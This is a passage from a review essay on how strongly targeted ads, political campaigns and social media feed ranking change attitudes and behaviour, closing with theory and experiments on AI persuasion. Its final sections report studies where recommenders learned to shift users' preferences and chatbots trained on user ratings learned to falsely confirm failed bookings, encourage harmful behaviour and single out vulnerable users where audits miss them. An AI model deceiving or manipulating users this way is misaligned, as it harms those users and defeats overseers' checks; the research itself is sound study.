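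A researcher planning a similar study could avoid part of the problem by assigning people at random before the platform chooses who sees the ad. Meta's "lift" tests do this by making a random group ineligible to see a campaign, then comparing everyone who was eligible with everyone who was not. That comparison gives an intention-to-treat effect for the whole campaign, including the algorithm's choice of viewers, so it does not isolate the effect of the ad's wording. Braun and Schwartz (2024) say that the A/B tests platforms offer for comparing two ads only "ostensibly" randomise delivery. Even if the platform first splits users at random, the algorithm may select different kinds of people from each half.

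Survey experiments avoid the problem because the researchers decide who sees each message. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) used three studies to compare political ads that matched people's personalities with ads that did not. Some participants also saw a pop-up warning about the targeting. The matched ads were more persuasive even with the warning, which supports the idea that matching can work and suggests that it does not depend entirely on being hidden. The studies measured how persuasive the messages were, but did not record purchases or votes.

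### Targeting in politics

Political campaigns have more difficulty improving their ad targeting than shops do, because they rarely find out how anyone voted. A shop learns within days whether an ad led to a sale, and its software can use that information to improve the targeting.

Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting*, estimated what targeting could achieve if a campaign had good data. MIT News' *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think* describes the two stages. In the first, more than 23,000 people watched one of many video ads about an immigration bill or a universal basic income, or received only basic information about the policy. The researchers used participants' answers to train a model to predict which ad would work best on which kind of person. In the second, they randomly assigned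 over 5,000 new participants to the basic information, a random ad, the ad with the best average result, or the ad the model selected for someone like them.

Choosing ads by one characteristic, such as party affiliation, was about 70% more effective than showing everyone the best single ad. This comparison is much fairer than the one with mismatched ads, because a competent campaign would test its ads and run the best one. Using as many as four characteristics, including age and moral values, added no further benefit. David Rand, one of the researchers, concluded that there was little evidence for the "micro" part of microtargeting.

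The 70% is a relative gain, so its importance depends on how well the untargeted ad works. If that ad raised support by 2 percentage points, a targeted ad would raise it by 3.4. The advantage of targeting also differed considerably between the two policies. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, note that both random and optimised messages moved opinion on basic income, but only microtargeting clearly shifted opinion on the immigration policy. The benefits of targeting were smaller still in a second experiment, which simulated a less common kind of campaign.

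Untargeted ads about presidential candidates have small effects. In *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) tested 49 ads from the 2016 American election in 59 experiments with 34,000 people. In most weeks between March and November, they showed a new sample one or two current campaign ads or, in the control group, a car insurance ad. Everyone then rated the candidates and said how they intended to vote.

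On average, an ad moved the rating of its target by 0.05 points on a five-point scale. It moved voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points in the direction the advertiser wanted, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.7 to 2.1 points, so the experiments could not distinguish this effect from zero. Participants had to watch the ad, so the average effect on ordinary viewers is presumably smaller.

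Coppock, Hill and Vavreck also looked for differences in how people responded to the same ad, which targeting needs in order to help a campaign. They found no reliable differences between Democrats, Republicans and independents, or between residents of closely contested states and others. Attack ads and positive ads worked about equally well. The effects varied little more between experiments than chance would produce.

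This result is compatible with a 70% gain from targeting. People already knew a great deal about Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton, whereas an immigration bill was probably less familiar and left more room for different arguments to suit different people. A 70% gain would also have been very small in absolute terms, raising the average effect on voting intentions from 0.7 to 1.2 percentage points.

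The 2016 experiments also show how a single study can mislead. One experiment in early May found that an ad had backfired by almost half a point on the five-point scale, and one in October found a benefit of more than half a point. Either result alone would have suggested a powerful ad. But across 59 comparisons, each based on a sample of one or two thousand people, chance alone could produce a few such results. If journals had published only the statistically significant ones, researchers might have invented theories to explain those ads' effects.

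Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024), in *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters*, avoided this publication bias by analysing one testing company's complete archive of 146 experiments by American campaigns in 2018 and 2020, covering 617 ads and over 500,000 respondents. The characteristics that predicted a successful ad in 2018 did not do so in 2020. A campaign therefore cannot rely on a fixed set of ad characteristics to persuade voters, and may have to keep running new tests.

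### From survey answers to votes

In 2018, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments on campaign contact, including doorstep visits, phone calls, post and advertising. Their best estimate of the average effect on people's choice of candidate in a general election was zero. When campaigns contacted people months ahead, any persuasion had faded by election day. They also wrote that "any persuasion near election day fails reliably" (quoted in Coppock, Green and Porter, 2022). They found rare exceptions, including when campaigns opposed candidates with unusually unpopular positions and had invested heavily in identifying persuadable voters. Profiling may therefore help in particular races, even if it contributes little on average.

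Coppock, Green and Porter tested digital ads that ran more than 1.1 million times. They randomised the ads by precinct, the smallest American voting district, and compared the Democratic share of the vote. Because they compared whole precincts, an algorithm that selects which residents see an ad cannot bias the result the way it could in the personality campaigns. The estimated effect was small and reasonably precise. Vote share is also the outcome that campaigns care about, and surveys cannot measure it directly.

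Average effects could still hide larger effects on the people a campaign targets. *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* makes this argument and cites a field experiment in which a social media campaign had no average effect but changed turnout in particular groups. Young Mie Kim's team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison recruited over 10,000 Americans to install an app that recorded the ads they saw in the six weeks before the 2016 election. People who saw vote-suppressing messages on Facebook were 1.9% less likely to vote than people who did not, according to On Wisconsin, the university's alumni magazine.

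Kim's team observed who saw the messages, but the advertisers and Facebook's algorithm chose the recipients and may have chosen people who were already less likely to vote. Eckles and colleagues identified the same weakness in the personality campaigns, but it is more serious here because the researchers did not control which ads ran. The result is still a useful warning against measuring only vote choice, because persuading someone to stay at home may be easier than persuading them to switch parties.

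### What inquiries found about Cambridge Analytica

Cambridge Analytica was a British consultancy that worked for Trump's 2016 campaign and advertised its ability to target voters by personality. It obtained data on up to 87 million Facebook users through a quiz app that also collected information about its users' friends. Many people came to believe the data had decided the election.

The official inquiries focused on how the company obtained and used the data. In 2019 the US Federal Trade Commission concluded that Cambridge Analytica had deceived Facebook users about what the app collected. In October 2020 the UK Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates data protection, gave Parliament its final findings, which were that the company had mostly used well-known methods and commonly available software. The company's models had some success at predicting the traits of people in the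 training data, but were probably much less accurate for anyone else. Internal messages showed that some staff doubted the work was reliable. The office also found no sign that the company had taken part in the 2016 referendum on EU membership, beyond some early discussions with the UK Independence Party.

Neither regulator estimated how many votes the advertising changed, and without a control group, the company's records could not have been used to do so. The experiments on political advertising make a large effect implausible, especially if the personality predictions were poor, but they do not rule out a small effect, which can matter in a close election. The Cambridge Analytica case is therefore strong evidence that a company can collect personal data on a vast scale without people's informed consent, but it gives no usable estimate of how much targeting influences behaviour.

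### Absolute effects and quality of design

The studies below measure two different effects of advertising. The personality campaigns and Tappin's experiment measure the gain from showing people a different ad, while the other political experiments measure the effect of contact with a campaign compared with no contact. A chatbot's total effect should be compared with the total effect of a targeted ad, not with the extra effect of targeting.

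| Method | Outcome | Absolute effect | Quality of design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personality-matched ads (Matz and colleagues) | Purchases or app installations | 0.005 to 0.15 pp more than mismatched or standard ads | Weak on cause: real behaviour and large samples, but the platform influenced who saw each ad |
| Policy ads chosen by one characteristic (Tappin and colleagues) | Stated support for a policy | About 1.7 times the effect of the best single ad, so the gain in points depends on that ad | Strong on cause: random assignment, but viewing was part of a survey |
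| Presidential campaign ads (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck) | Candidate rating and voting intention | 0.05 points out of five; 0.7 pp, not distinguishable from zero | Strong on cause: 59 randomised experiments, but with survey answers straight after viewing |
| Campaign contact of many kinds (Kalla and Broockman) | Choice of candidate in general elections | About zero on average | Strong: 49 randomised field experiments |
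| Digital ads assigned by precinct (Coppock, Green and Porter) | Democratic share of the vote | Small | Strong: random assignment and voting results |
| Targeted vote-suppression ads (*Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout*) | Turnout | 1.9% lower among people who saw them | Weak on cause: real exposure, but no random assignment |
| Cambridge Analytica's targeting | Votes in 2016 | Unknown | No control group |

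## What recommender systems do to attitudes and time use

A social media feed is a selection of posts that many people wrote for their own reasons, whereas an advertisement is one message with one purpose. Researchers have run randomised experiments on how that selection affects users of Facebook, Instagram, Reddit and X (formerly Twitter). The largest effects on attitudes are around a tenth of a standard deviation, and several studies detected no effect.

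### How a feed orders posts

The weighted sum behind an engagement-ranked feed can favour provocative posts. With the invented weights used earlier (1 for a like, 10 for a reply, −50 for a block), a post with a 4% chance of a like, a 5% chance of a reply and a 0.2% chance of a block scores 0.04 + 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.44. It ranks above the earlier example, which had a 10% chance of a like but scored only 0.25. The formula has no term for anger and counts angry and friendly replies equally, so a post can rank higher by provoking angry replies.

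Most experiments compare this kind of feed with a chronological one, which shows posts from the accounts a person follows, newest first. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) recorded the first 100 posts that hundreds of X users would see under each setting in 2023. Posts in the algorithmic feed averaged 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed. Posts from news organisations were 58% less common in the algorithmic feed, and those from political activists 27% more common. Switching between the two settings therefore changes the topics, authors and order of posts at once.

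### Small effects on very large numbers of people

In a one-week experiment in January 2012, Facebook hid some posts containing positive words from one group of users and some posts containing negative words from another. Each such post had a 10% to 90% chance of being hidden, depending on the user. For control groups, Facebook hid a similar share of posts at random. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014), in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*, counted the emotional words in what the 689,003 users wrote.

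When users saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words in their own posts fell by 0.1 percentage points and the share of negative words rose by 0.04 points. Hiding negative posts had the opposite effects. The changes ranged from 0.001 to 0.02 standard deviations. People who posted that week wrote roughly 200 words each, so the largest change amounts to about one fewer positive word for every five people. Kramer and colleagues argued that such small effects still matter, because even a change of 0.001 standard deviations would have corresponded to hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day across Facebook in early 2013.

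Word counts are an indirect measure of emotion, since people may match the tone of what they read without feeling any different. The users did not know about the test, so it measured hidden influence. The researchers treated acceptance of Facebook's data policy as informed consent, and the journal later published an editorial expression of concern.

*A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (Bond, Fariss and colleagues, 2012) tested whether Facebook messages encouraging people to vote changed behaviour outside the platform, in this case turnout in the 2010 congressional elections. The researchers matched about 6 million users to public voting records. They estimated that the messages directly led 60,000 more people to vote, and that another 280,000 voted because their friends had seen the messages. The direct effect was about 0.4 percentage points among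 users who logged in on election day.

In *Social influence and political mobilization*, Jones, Bond and colleagues (2017) repeated the test in the 2012 presidential election. Users saw a banner with a reminder, a link to polling places, a button for telling friends they had voted, and the names of friends who had already pressed it. Some also saw posts in their feeds about friends who had voted. Together, the banner and posts raised turnout by an estimated 0.24 percentage points, or about one extra voter for every 420 people.

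The estimated total comes from multiplying that effect by the 14.5 million treated users whose voting records the researchers could match, then dividing by 0.40 because the records covered only 40% of registered voters:

0.0024 × 14.5 million ÷ 0.40 ≈ 90,000 extra voters

Each close friend in the banner group raised a person's chance of voting by about 0.10 percentage points. With five close friends per person, this adds another 180,000 voters. But the 95% confidence interval for the direct effect runs from 0.03 to 0.44 points. Multiplied by the large population, that range gives a direct total of anywhere from about 11,000 to 160,000 voters.

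These experiments tested an open reminder to vote, so they provide little evidence about manipulation or ranking. In the 2012 test, the posts about friends who had voted were the part closest to ranking. Their direct effect on recipients' turnout was 0.10 points, too small to distinguish from chance, and Jones and colleagues found no sign that the posts affected turnout among recipients' friends.

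### Replacing the algorithm during the 2020 election

In 2020, Meta worked with outside academics on a set of experiments that changed how feeds were ranked. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) summarises them. In the best-known experiment, Andrew Guess and colleagues gave a random group of consenting Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed from 24 September to 23 December, while a control group kept the normal algorithm.

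On Facebook, the new feed raised the share of posts from untrustworthy sources by more than two thirds and cut the share of uncivil content by almost half. It also reduced posts from politically like-minded sources from 53.7% to 48.1% of the feed. Yet Guess and colleagues found no significant effect on political knowledge, turnout or affective polarisation (the gap between people's feelings about their own party and the opposing one). Other teams removed all reshared posts from Facebook feeds or cut content from like-minded sources by about a third. Neither change had a detectable effect on polarisation.

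"No detectable effect" here means an effect smaller than about 0.03 standard deviations, the smallest change in polarisation that Guess and colleagues designed their study to detect. The chronological feed's effects may also have cancelled out, since it showed people less incivility but more untrustworthy content.

The dispute over the study concerns what the control group saw. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that Meta introduced 63 emergency changes to Facebook's feed around the election, partly to limit false claims of voter fraud. Guess and colleagues did not report these changes. The study therefore compared the chronological feed with an algorithm that Meta had temporarily altered.

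In a separate dataset, Bagchi and colleagues found that the share of news views from untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24% during a period that overlapped with the experiment. Guess and colleagues had reported that untrustworthy content was 40.9% less common in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. If the emergency changes caused the whole 24% fall and applied throughout the study, untrustworthy content would have been about 22% less common in the normal algorithmic feed than in the chronological one (0.591 ÷ 0.76 ≈ 0.78). This estimate is rough because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently and the fall began on 3 November, almost six weeks into the experiment.

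The criticism applies most directly to the claim that Facebook's algorithm protects people from misinformation. The results on attitudes still describe what happened when people left the feed Meta was running at the time, but that may not have been its usual feed. Guess and colleagues acknowledged that a different ranking system might have produced different results. Researchers have no reliable way to learn when a platform changes its ranking system, because platforms are not required to register these changes.

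### Changing the feed on X

Researchers can run experiments without depending on a platform by using a browser extension that reorders posts before they appear on the screen. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, used one with 1,256 Americans on X in the summer of 2024. *Science* published the study in 2025. A language model flagged political posts that had at least four of eight features, such as hostility towards the other party and support for undemocratic practices. After three days of normal use, the extension moved flagged posts down one group's feeds and added extra ones to another's for a week. Each group had its own control group.

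People who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the opposing party on a scale from 0 to 100, while people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. Both estimates are imprecise, and the 95% confidence interval for the first runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees. In surveys inside the feed, which measure emotion more directly than Facebook's word counts, people who saw fewer hostile posts also reported about 5 points less anger and 4 points less sadness on 100-point scales. These emotional effects were no longer detectable in the survey after the experiment. About 74% of participants said they had not noticed any effect on their experience of X, so the feed could affect people's attitudes without their noticing.

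*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative rankings over six months around the 2024 US election. A browser extension altered the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of 9,386 people, for example by promoting posts that showed compassion or adding articles from reliable news outlets. On average, the five rankings reduced polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's ratings of the two parties shrank by 1.5 degrees, which is about how much it has grown every two and a half years in the United States recently. An effect of 0.027 standard deviations is just below the smallest that the 2020 study was designed to detect, so the two results are compatible.

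Gauthier and colleagues tested X's actual algorithm, whereas the two experiments above tested researchers' own rankings. Gauthier's team randomly assigned 4,965 active users to the algorithmic or the chronological setting for seven weeks in 2023. Some participants had previously used the algorithmic setting and others the chronological one, so the team could separately measure the effects of switching the algorithm on and switching it off.

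Switching users from the chronological feed to the algorithm moved an overall index of political attitudes 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For example, 25.2% of people assigned to switch considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those assigned to stay on the chronological feed. Negative views of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, were 7.4 percentage points more common among those assigned to switch. Polarisation and party identification did not change. These are intention-to-treat effects, so they include the minority who did not keep to their assigned setting.

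Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect, even though this part of the study had about three times as many participants. Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the accounts people followed. Users who switched the algorithm on began following more conservative activists, whose posts then appeared in their chronological feeds too. People who had used the algorithm for years might already follow such accounts and would keep seeing their posts after switching it off. This could also explain why the chronological feed had no detectable effect on attitudes in the 2020 study.

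One weakness in the evidence for this asymmetry is that the effect of switching on the algorithmic feed comes from about 1,200 people who had been using the chronological feed, which was not X's default. They were older and more educated than the other participants, and reweighting the data to account for such differences did not change the result. But people who choose a chronological feed may also differ in unmeasured ways, such as a stronger wish to control what they see. The effect also varied considerably around the average, since Democrats' views were largely unaffected.

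### Time spent and habits

If platforms rank posts to hold attention, changing the ranking should reduce the time people spend. The experiments only partly support this:

| Change | Platform | Effect on use |
|---|---|---|
| Chronological instead of algorithmic feed (Guess and colleagues) | Facebook and Instagram | Substantially less time and fewer likes, comments and reshares |
| No reshared posts (2020 election studies) | Facebook | About 5% less time |
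| Average of five alternative rankings (Stray and colleagues) | Facebook | 0.37 minutes less active use a day |
| Average of five alternative rankings (Stray and colleagues) | Reddit | 0.20 minutes less a day |
| Average of five alternative rankings (Stray and colleagues) | X | 0.32 minutes more a day |
| Hostile posts moved down or added (Piccardi and colleagues) | X | No detectable change |
| Algorithm switched on (Gauthier and colleagues) | X | 5.2 pp more people kept up or increased their use |

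People who spend less time on one platform may spend that time on another. According to Iyer, the chronological feed increased time on TikTok by 36% (2.2 hours) and on YouTube by 20% (5.6 hours) over the whole 2020 study. Researchers who recorded only Facebook and Instagram use would have counted those hours as time away from social media.

These figures don't show whether people wanted to spend that time. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) tested this in *Digital Addiction* with about 2,000 American adults who installed an Android app that recorded their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The researchers looked for two components of addiction: habit formation, where using an app now makes a person want it more later, and self-control problems, where people use an app more than they would choose to in advance.

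To test for habit, researchers paid a random group $2.50 for each hour they cut from their app use over three weeks. Use fell by 39%, or 56 minutes a day. Six weeks after the payments ended, it was still 12 minutes a day below the control group's. To test for self-control problems, the researchers gave another random group a tool for setting daily limits on each app. Although there was no reward for using the tool, 89% of the group used it, and the group's average use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. People who were happy with their use would have had little reason to limit it.

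The researchers then fitted an economic model to both results. Their policy brief, *Digital addiction* (2026), reports that self-control problems, made worse by habit, account for 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day. The amount was under 10 minutes for 22% of participants and over 100 minutes for 13%. The experiment ran in 2020, during the pandemic and before short videos became so common, and its participants were not representative of American adults. The researchers also guided people through setting their limits, which probably made the tool more effective than it would be in ordinary use.

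The 31% comes from a model that compares people with hypothetical versions of themselves who have no self-control problems, while the feed stays the same, so it is not the share of use that ranking causes. Someone might also stay up too late reading a chronological feed or messages from friends. The figure is relevant to Noggle's account of manipulation, which includes pressure that gets people to act against their better judgement. But a researcher would have to show that a design feature exerted the pressure, for instance by removing autoplay or endless scrolling for randomly chosen users and measuring how much unwanted use disappeared. The distinction between wanted and unwanted use also matters for people who become attached to chatbots.

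People can also use a platform more than they want to and still benefit greatly from it overall. Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cost American users about $20 billion a year, while individual platforms bring them benefits worth $50 billion to more than $300 billion. In the experiment, paying people to cut down raised their overall well-being by only 0.09 standard deviations.

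### Effects that user-level experiments miss

Most of these experiments compare individual users, which works less well if one person's feed also affects their friends, as it may on a social network. Suppose a new ranking makes the people who receive it 3 points less hostile, and their calmer posts make the control group 1 point less hostile. The researchers would measure a difference of 2 points, although giving everyone the new ranking would reduce hostility by at least 3 points. The voting experiments could estimate effects on friends because Facebook knew who interacted with whom. In 2012, those effects were about twice the direct effect.

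In the 2020 study, people with a chronological feed still saw posts from friends whose own feeds were algorithmic. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) uses a model to estimate what would happen if every user received a chronological feed. Engagement fell by 1.5 retweets per user on average, but it rose in about a third of the simulations. Retweets also became more evenly spread across the accounts that people already followed. These predictions depend on assumptions about how people would react to a change that the researchers did not make.

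The effects of long exposure are even harder to measure. American polarisation has risen by about 0.6 degrees a year, according to Stray and colleagues. If feed ranking caused half of that rise, three months would add less than 0.1 degrees, far too little for any of these experiments to detect. But researchers cannot estimate a long-term effect by multiplying a short-term one by the number of years, because people may adapt or lose interest. Some theoretical models predict that recommenders gradually shift users' preferences, which an experiment lasting a few weeks could also miss. Taking long-standing users off an algorithm does not show what they would have been like if they had never used it, particularly if it has already influenced whom they follow.

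Ranking may also change what people write. If provocative posts reach more readers, journalists, politicians and other creators have a reason to write more of them, and the control group sees those posts too. An extension that alters the feeds of a few thousand people barely changes those incentives. Stray and colleagues expect that a platform adopting one of their rankings for all its users would reduce polarisation by more than they measured, partly because creators would adapt and partly because their extension did not work on phones. To test this, a platform would have to change the ranking for whole communities of users and creators and compare them with communities that kept the old one.

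## What theory predicts about the size of the difference

Advertising and feed ranking have mostly had small effects in randomised experiments. Theory gives some reasons to expect larger effects from conversational AI, which can choose from far more messages and whose training may reward manipulation that nobody intended. There are also reasons to expect much of that advantage to disappear in ordinary use, where people ignore most messages and reject many of the others. Researchers can test the predictions that follow from each argument.

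### When targeting helps

Targeting makes a campaign more effective only if different messages work best on different people. Let t_m(x) be the effect of message m on a person with profile x. A perfectly targeted campaign shows each person the message that works best on people with that profile. An untargeted campaign shows everyone the message with the largest average effect. The gain from targeting is the difference between the two:

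Gain = E[max over m of t_m(x)] − max over m of E[t_m(x)]

Here E means the average over the whole audience. Suppose the audience consists of two equal groups and the campaign has two messages, with these effects in percentage points:

| Strategy | Group 1 | Group 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message A for everyone | 4.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Message B for everyone | 1.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Best message for each group | 4.0 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
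| Targeting with profiles that are 70% accurate | 3.1 | 2.7 | 2.9 |

Perfect targeting gains 0.5 points over showing everyone message A. If the profiles are only 70% accurate, three in ten people in each group get the wrong message. Group 1 then averages 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 1 = 3.1 points and group 2 averages 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 2 = 2.7, so the campaign does slightly worse than it would without targeting. In this example, targeting helps only if the profiles are more than 75% accurate.

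The campaign could avoid the loss by testing both messages on the people its profiles label as group 2. Three in ten of them belong to group 1, so message A moves them by 2.6 points on average and message B by 2.4. The campaign would then show everyone message A, and the inaccurate profiles would have no effect on the result.

Targeting may not help even when some people are much easier to persuade than others. If message B moved group 1 by 3 points and group 2 by 1, group 1 would be much easier to persuade, but message A would be best for both groups, so there would be no reason to show them different messages. The crossword campaign came close to this, because the ad written for people low in openness did best with both audiences. Knowing who is easy to persuade can still save money, since a campaign can stop paying to reach everyone else.

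The formula therefore predicts modest gains unless the best message varies a lot between people and the profile shows which message works best for each person. That fits the finding by Tappin and colleagues that targeting on one characteristic worked as well as targeting on several. To test the prediction, researchers need to choose the messages using one sample and measure their effects in another. If they use the same sample for both, some message will look best in each group by chance, and the formula will show a gain even if every message is equally effective.

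### Choosing from more messages

A microtargeted campaign chooses from a set of ready-made messages, S. A chatbot chooses from the set of everything it could write, G. If G includes every message in S, the chatbot's best option cannot be worse than the campaign's, because it could always send the same message:

max over m in G of t_m(x) ≥ max over m in S of t_m(x)

The same reasoning applies to whole conversations, since reciting a fixed script is one of the many ways a chatbot could respond to a user.

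The argument fails if the chatbot cannot reproduce the older message. A text-only chatbot cannot show a video, and it cannot name friends who have already voted, which Facebook's election banner did. An identically worded recommendation may also be less persuasive from a chatbot than from a friend. A developer's safety rules may prevent a chatbot from making a false claim that an advertiser would risk.

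Even if the chatbot can reproduce every existing message, the inequality applies only to its best option, which it may not pick. Suppose the effects of possible messages follow a bell curve with an average of 2 percentage points and a standard deviation of 0.5. The table compares the expected effect of the chosen message when the chooser knows every message's true effect with the expected effect when it relies on predictions that have a correlation of only 0.3 with the true effects.

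| Messages to choose from | Effect with perfect knowledge | Effect with weak predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.77 pp | 2.23 pp |
| 100 | 3.25 pp | 2.38 pp |
| 1,000 | 3.62 pp | 2.49 pp |
| 10,000 | 3.93 pp | 2.58 pp |

Each tenfold increase in the number of messages brings a smaller gain than the one before. A chatbot that chooses from 10,000 messages using weak predictions does worse than an advertiser who has thoroughly tested ten. The real gain may be smaller still, because the table assumes the messages are independent, whereas a language model's drafts often resemble one another.

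These figures assume that the messages' effects follow a bell curve. If a few rare messages work far better than the rest, a larger search is more likely to find one, and the gains may shrink more slowly. A chatbot that can answer a person's particular objection may also have better messages on average, as well as more of them. However, the effects of the 2016 presidential ads varied by little more than chance would produce, which would leave little for a larger search to find. Researchers could compare the best of ten messages with the best of a hundred on new participants, then repeat the test on a topic people know less about.

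### The user as something the system can change

So far, the person's profile has stayed fixed while the system looks for the best message. Over many interactions, though, the system's choices may also change the person. Researchers describe this as a decision process. At each step t the user is in some state u_t, which includes her interests and opinions. The system takes an action a_t, such as showing a post, and receives a reward r, such as a click. Her next state depends on both her current state and the action. Training searches for the behaviour that maximises

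E[Σ γ^t × r(u_t, a_t)]

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the system gives to later rewards. If γ is 0, only the next click counts. When γ is close to 1, a post that gets no click can still be worth showing if it changes the user in a way that produces more clicks later.

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, simulated such a system recommending 30 political posts to each user. One type of simulated user started with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10% chance of clicking on a right-wing one. Showing her only left-wing posts would produce about 12 clicks if her opinions never changed. But the researchers assumed that opposing posts make people more partisan. If eight right-wing posts raised her chance of clicking on left-wing posts to 75%, the maximum in the simulation, then showing her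 those eight followed by 22 left-wing posts would produce an expected 8 × 0.10 + 22 × 0.75 = 17.3 clicks.

The trained system behaved much like this. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session finding out what they liked, the second quarter showing them mostly right-wing posts, and the second half showing them left-wing posts. It did the reverse with right-wing users and did not shift centrists' opinions. However, a crude strategy that recommended ten posts at random and then stuck with whichever source had done best earned a similar reward. Training produced the polarising strategy even though it brought little extra engagement, so how much a system manipulates users need not match the commercial benefit.

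Kasirzadeh and Evans say that a system exploits user tampering if its recommendations differ from those the same training would have produced in a world where posts could not change opinions. Researchers can run that comparison in a simulation, but they cannot stop posts from changing real users' opinions.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) shows that rewarding only immediate clicks may not remove the problem. A recommender can predict clicks more accurately by learning about its users, but also by making them more predictable or driving away those who are hard to predict. Krueger and colleagues distinguish an incentive that is present from one the training method can detect and one the system acts on.

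They tested this with a simple game in which an agent that cooperates loses half a point now and gains one point in the next round. Agents that learned only from the current round almost never cooperated. They then trained groups of agents in parallel and repeatedly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Many of the resulting agents cooperated, because the selection favoured those that were benefiting from their earlier cooperation. By the same logic, a company that tests several recommenders for a month and keeps the most successful one may select for long-term influence on users, even if each recommender trains only on immediate clicks.

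In a simulated news service, the same selection method improved accuracy faster but also changed users' interests more. The difference appeared only among recommenders that were more than 60% accurate, which suggests that weaker ones could not exploit the incentive. Krueger and colleagues programmed the simulation to increase users' interest in a topic whenever it showed them an article on it, so the results cannot indicate how easily real users' interests change.

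Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, measured how such changes affect the simulated user. They scored each recommender's choices by the preferences users had at the time, by their initial preferences, and by the preferences they would have developed with a random feed:

| Recommender | Score by current preferences | Score by initial preferences | Score by random-feed preferences |
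|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Trained on long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Trained on long-term engagement, with a penalty for shifting preferences | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Training for the long term raised engagement by 31% but made the recommendations worthless by the users' original standards. A platform that recorded only engagement would see an improvement. The penalty reversed the damage but reduced engagement by about 30%. Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which changing preferences would benefit the recommender, so the sizes of these effects do not apply to real platforms. In principle, a platform could use their method and its own past data to predict, before deploying a new recommender, how it would shift users' preferences.

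Some developers do aim for long-term engagement. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) defines the ideal objective for recommending Pins, the posts on Pinterest, by whether users return and remain active, and its formula allows for users changing over time. A recommender could score higher on such an objective by changing what people want.

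The strength of this incentive depends on how easily the system can influence people, as Carroll and colleagues point out in their 2023 analysis of manipulation. If a feed can barely change someone's attitudes, manipulation brings little extra reward in training. It would bring more for a more persuasive chatbot, so persuasive power and the incentive to manipulate may grow together. The theory predicts that systems trained on users' responses over longer periods will change preferences more than systems trained on immediate responses. To test that on a real platform, researchers would have to randomly assign users to the two kinds of system for months and measure their preferences outside the platform.

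### Training on users' approval

Training chatbots on users' ratings can create the same incentive. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started with a safety-trained version of Meta's small Llama 3 model. Other language models played its users and rated its replies, and training made well-rated replies more common. The researchers repeated this cycle until the ratings stopped improving.

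They tested four situations, with a different problem emerging in each:

- **Therapy.** Users wanted support for harmful behaviour, such as drug use, and the chatbot began to encourage it.
- **Booking.** The booking tool failed, but users could not see the error. The chatbot began to tell them that the booking had succeeded, or to talk them out of the trip.
- **Advice.** Users were unsure whether to try something harmful. The chatbot left out the risks, and more users went ahead.
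- **Politics.** The chatbot agreed strongly with users' opinions, however extreme.

In a further therapy test, only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The chatbot still learned to recognise these users from their background information and gave them such encouragement, while giving the others appropriate advice. This happened even when the information did not describe them as gullible. Such targeting is easy to miss, since an auditor who read 50 random conversations would have a 36% chance (0.98^50) of seeing none with a vulnerable user. If manipulation changed vulnerable users' behaviour by 10 percentage points and had no effect on anyone else, the average effect across all users would be only 0.2 points.

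Standard tests of toxicity and sycophancy (agreeing with users or flattering them regardless of accuracy) often failed to detect these changes. Adding safety examples during training improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations worked better in some settings. In booking, it stopped the false confirmations but led the chatbot to discourage people from booking, which is harder to recognise as manipulation.

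Williams and colleagues found similar problems with Google's Gemma 2 models, including one about three times as large as the Llama model. They did not test real users, and they acknowledge that the advice setting was unrealistic. They tried training over conversations of up to ten steps, but harmful behaviour did not increase significantly, perhaps because the training was unstable. Their results show that training can make models more prone to manipulate users, but not how far the resulting tactics would change people's behaviour.

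The closest later replication, *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026), reused the therapy and politics situations. It found that safety training affects how much harmful behaviour emerges, but whether it increases or reduces that behaviour depends on how researchers design the environment. A company therefore cannot assume that safety training that works in one product will work in another.

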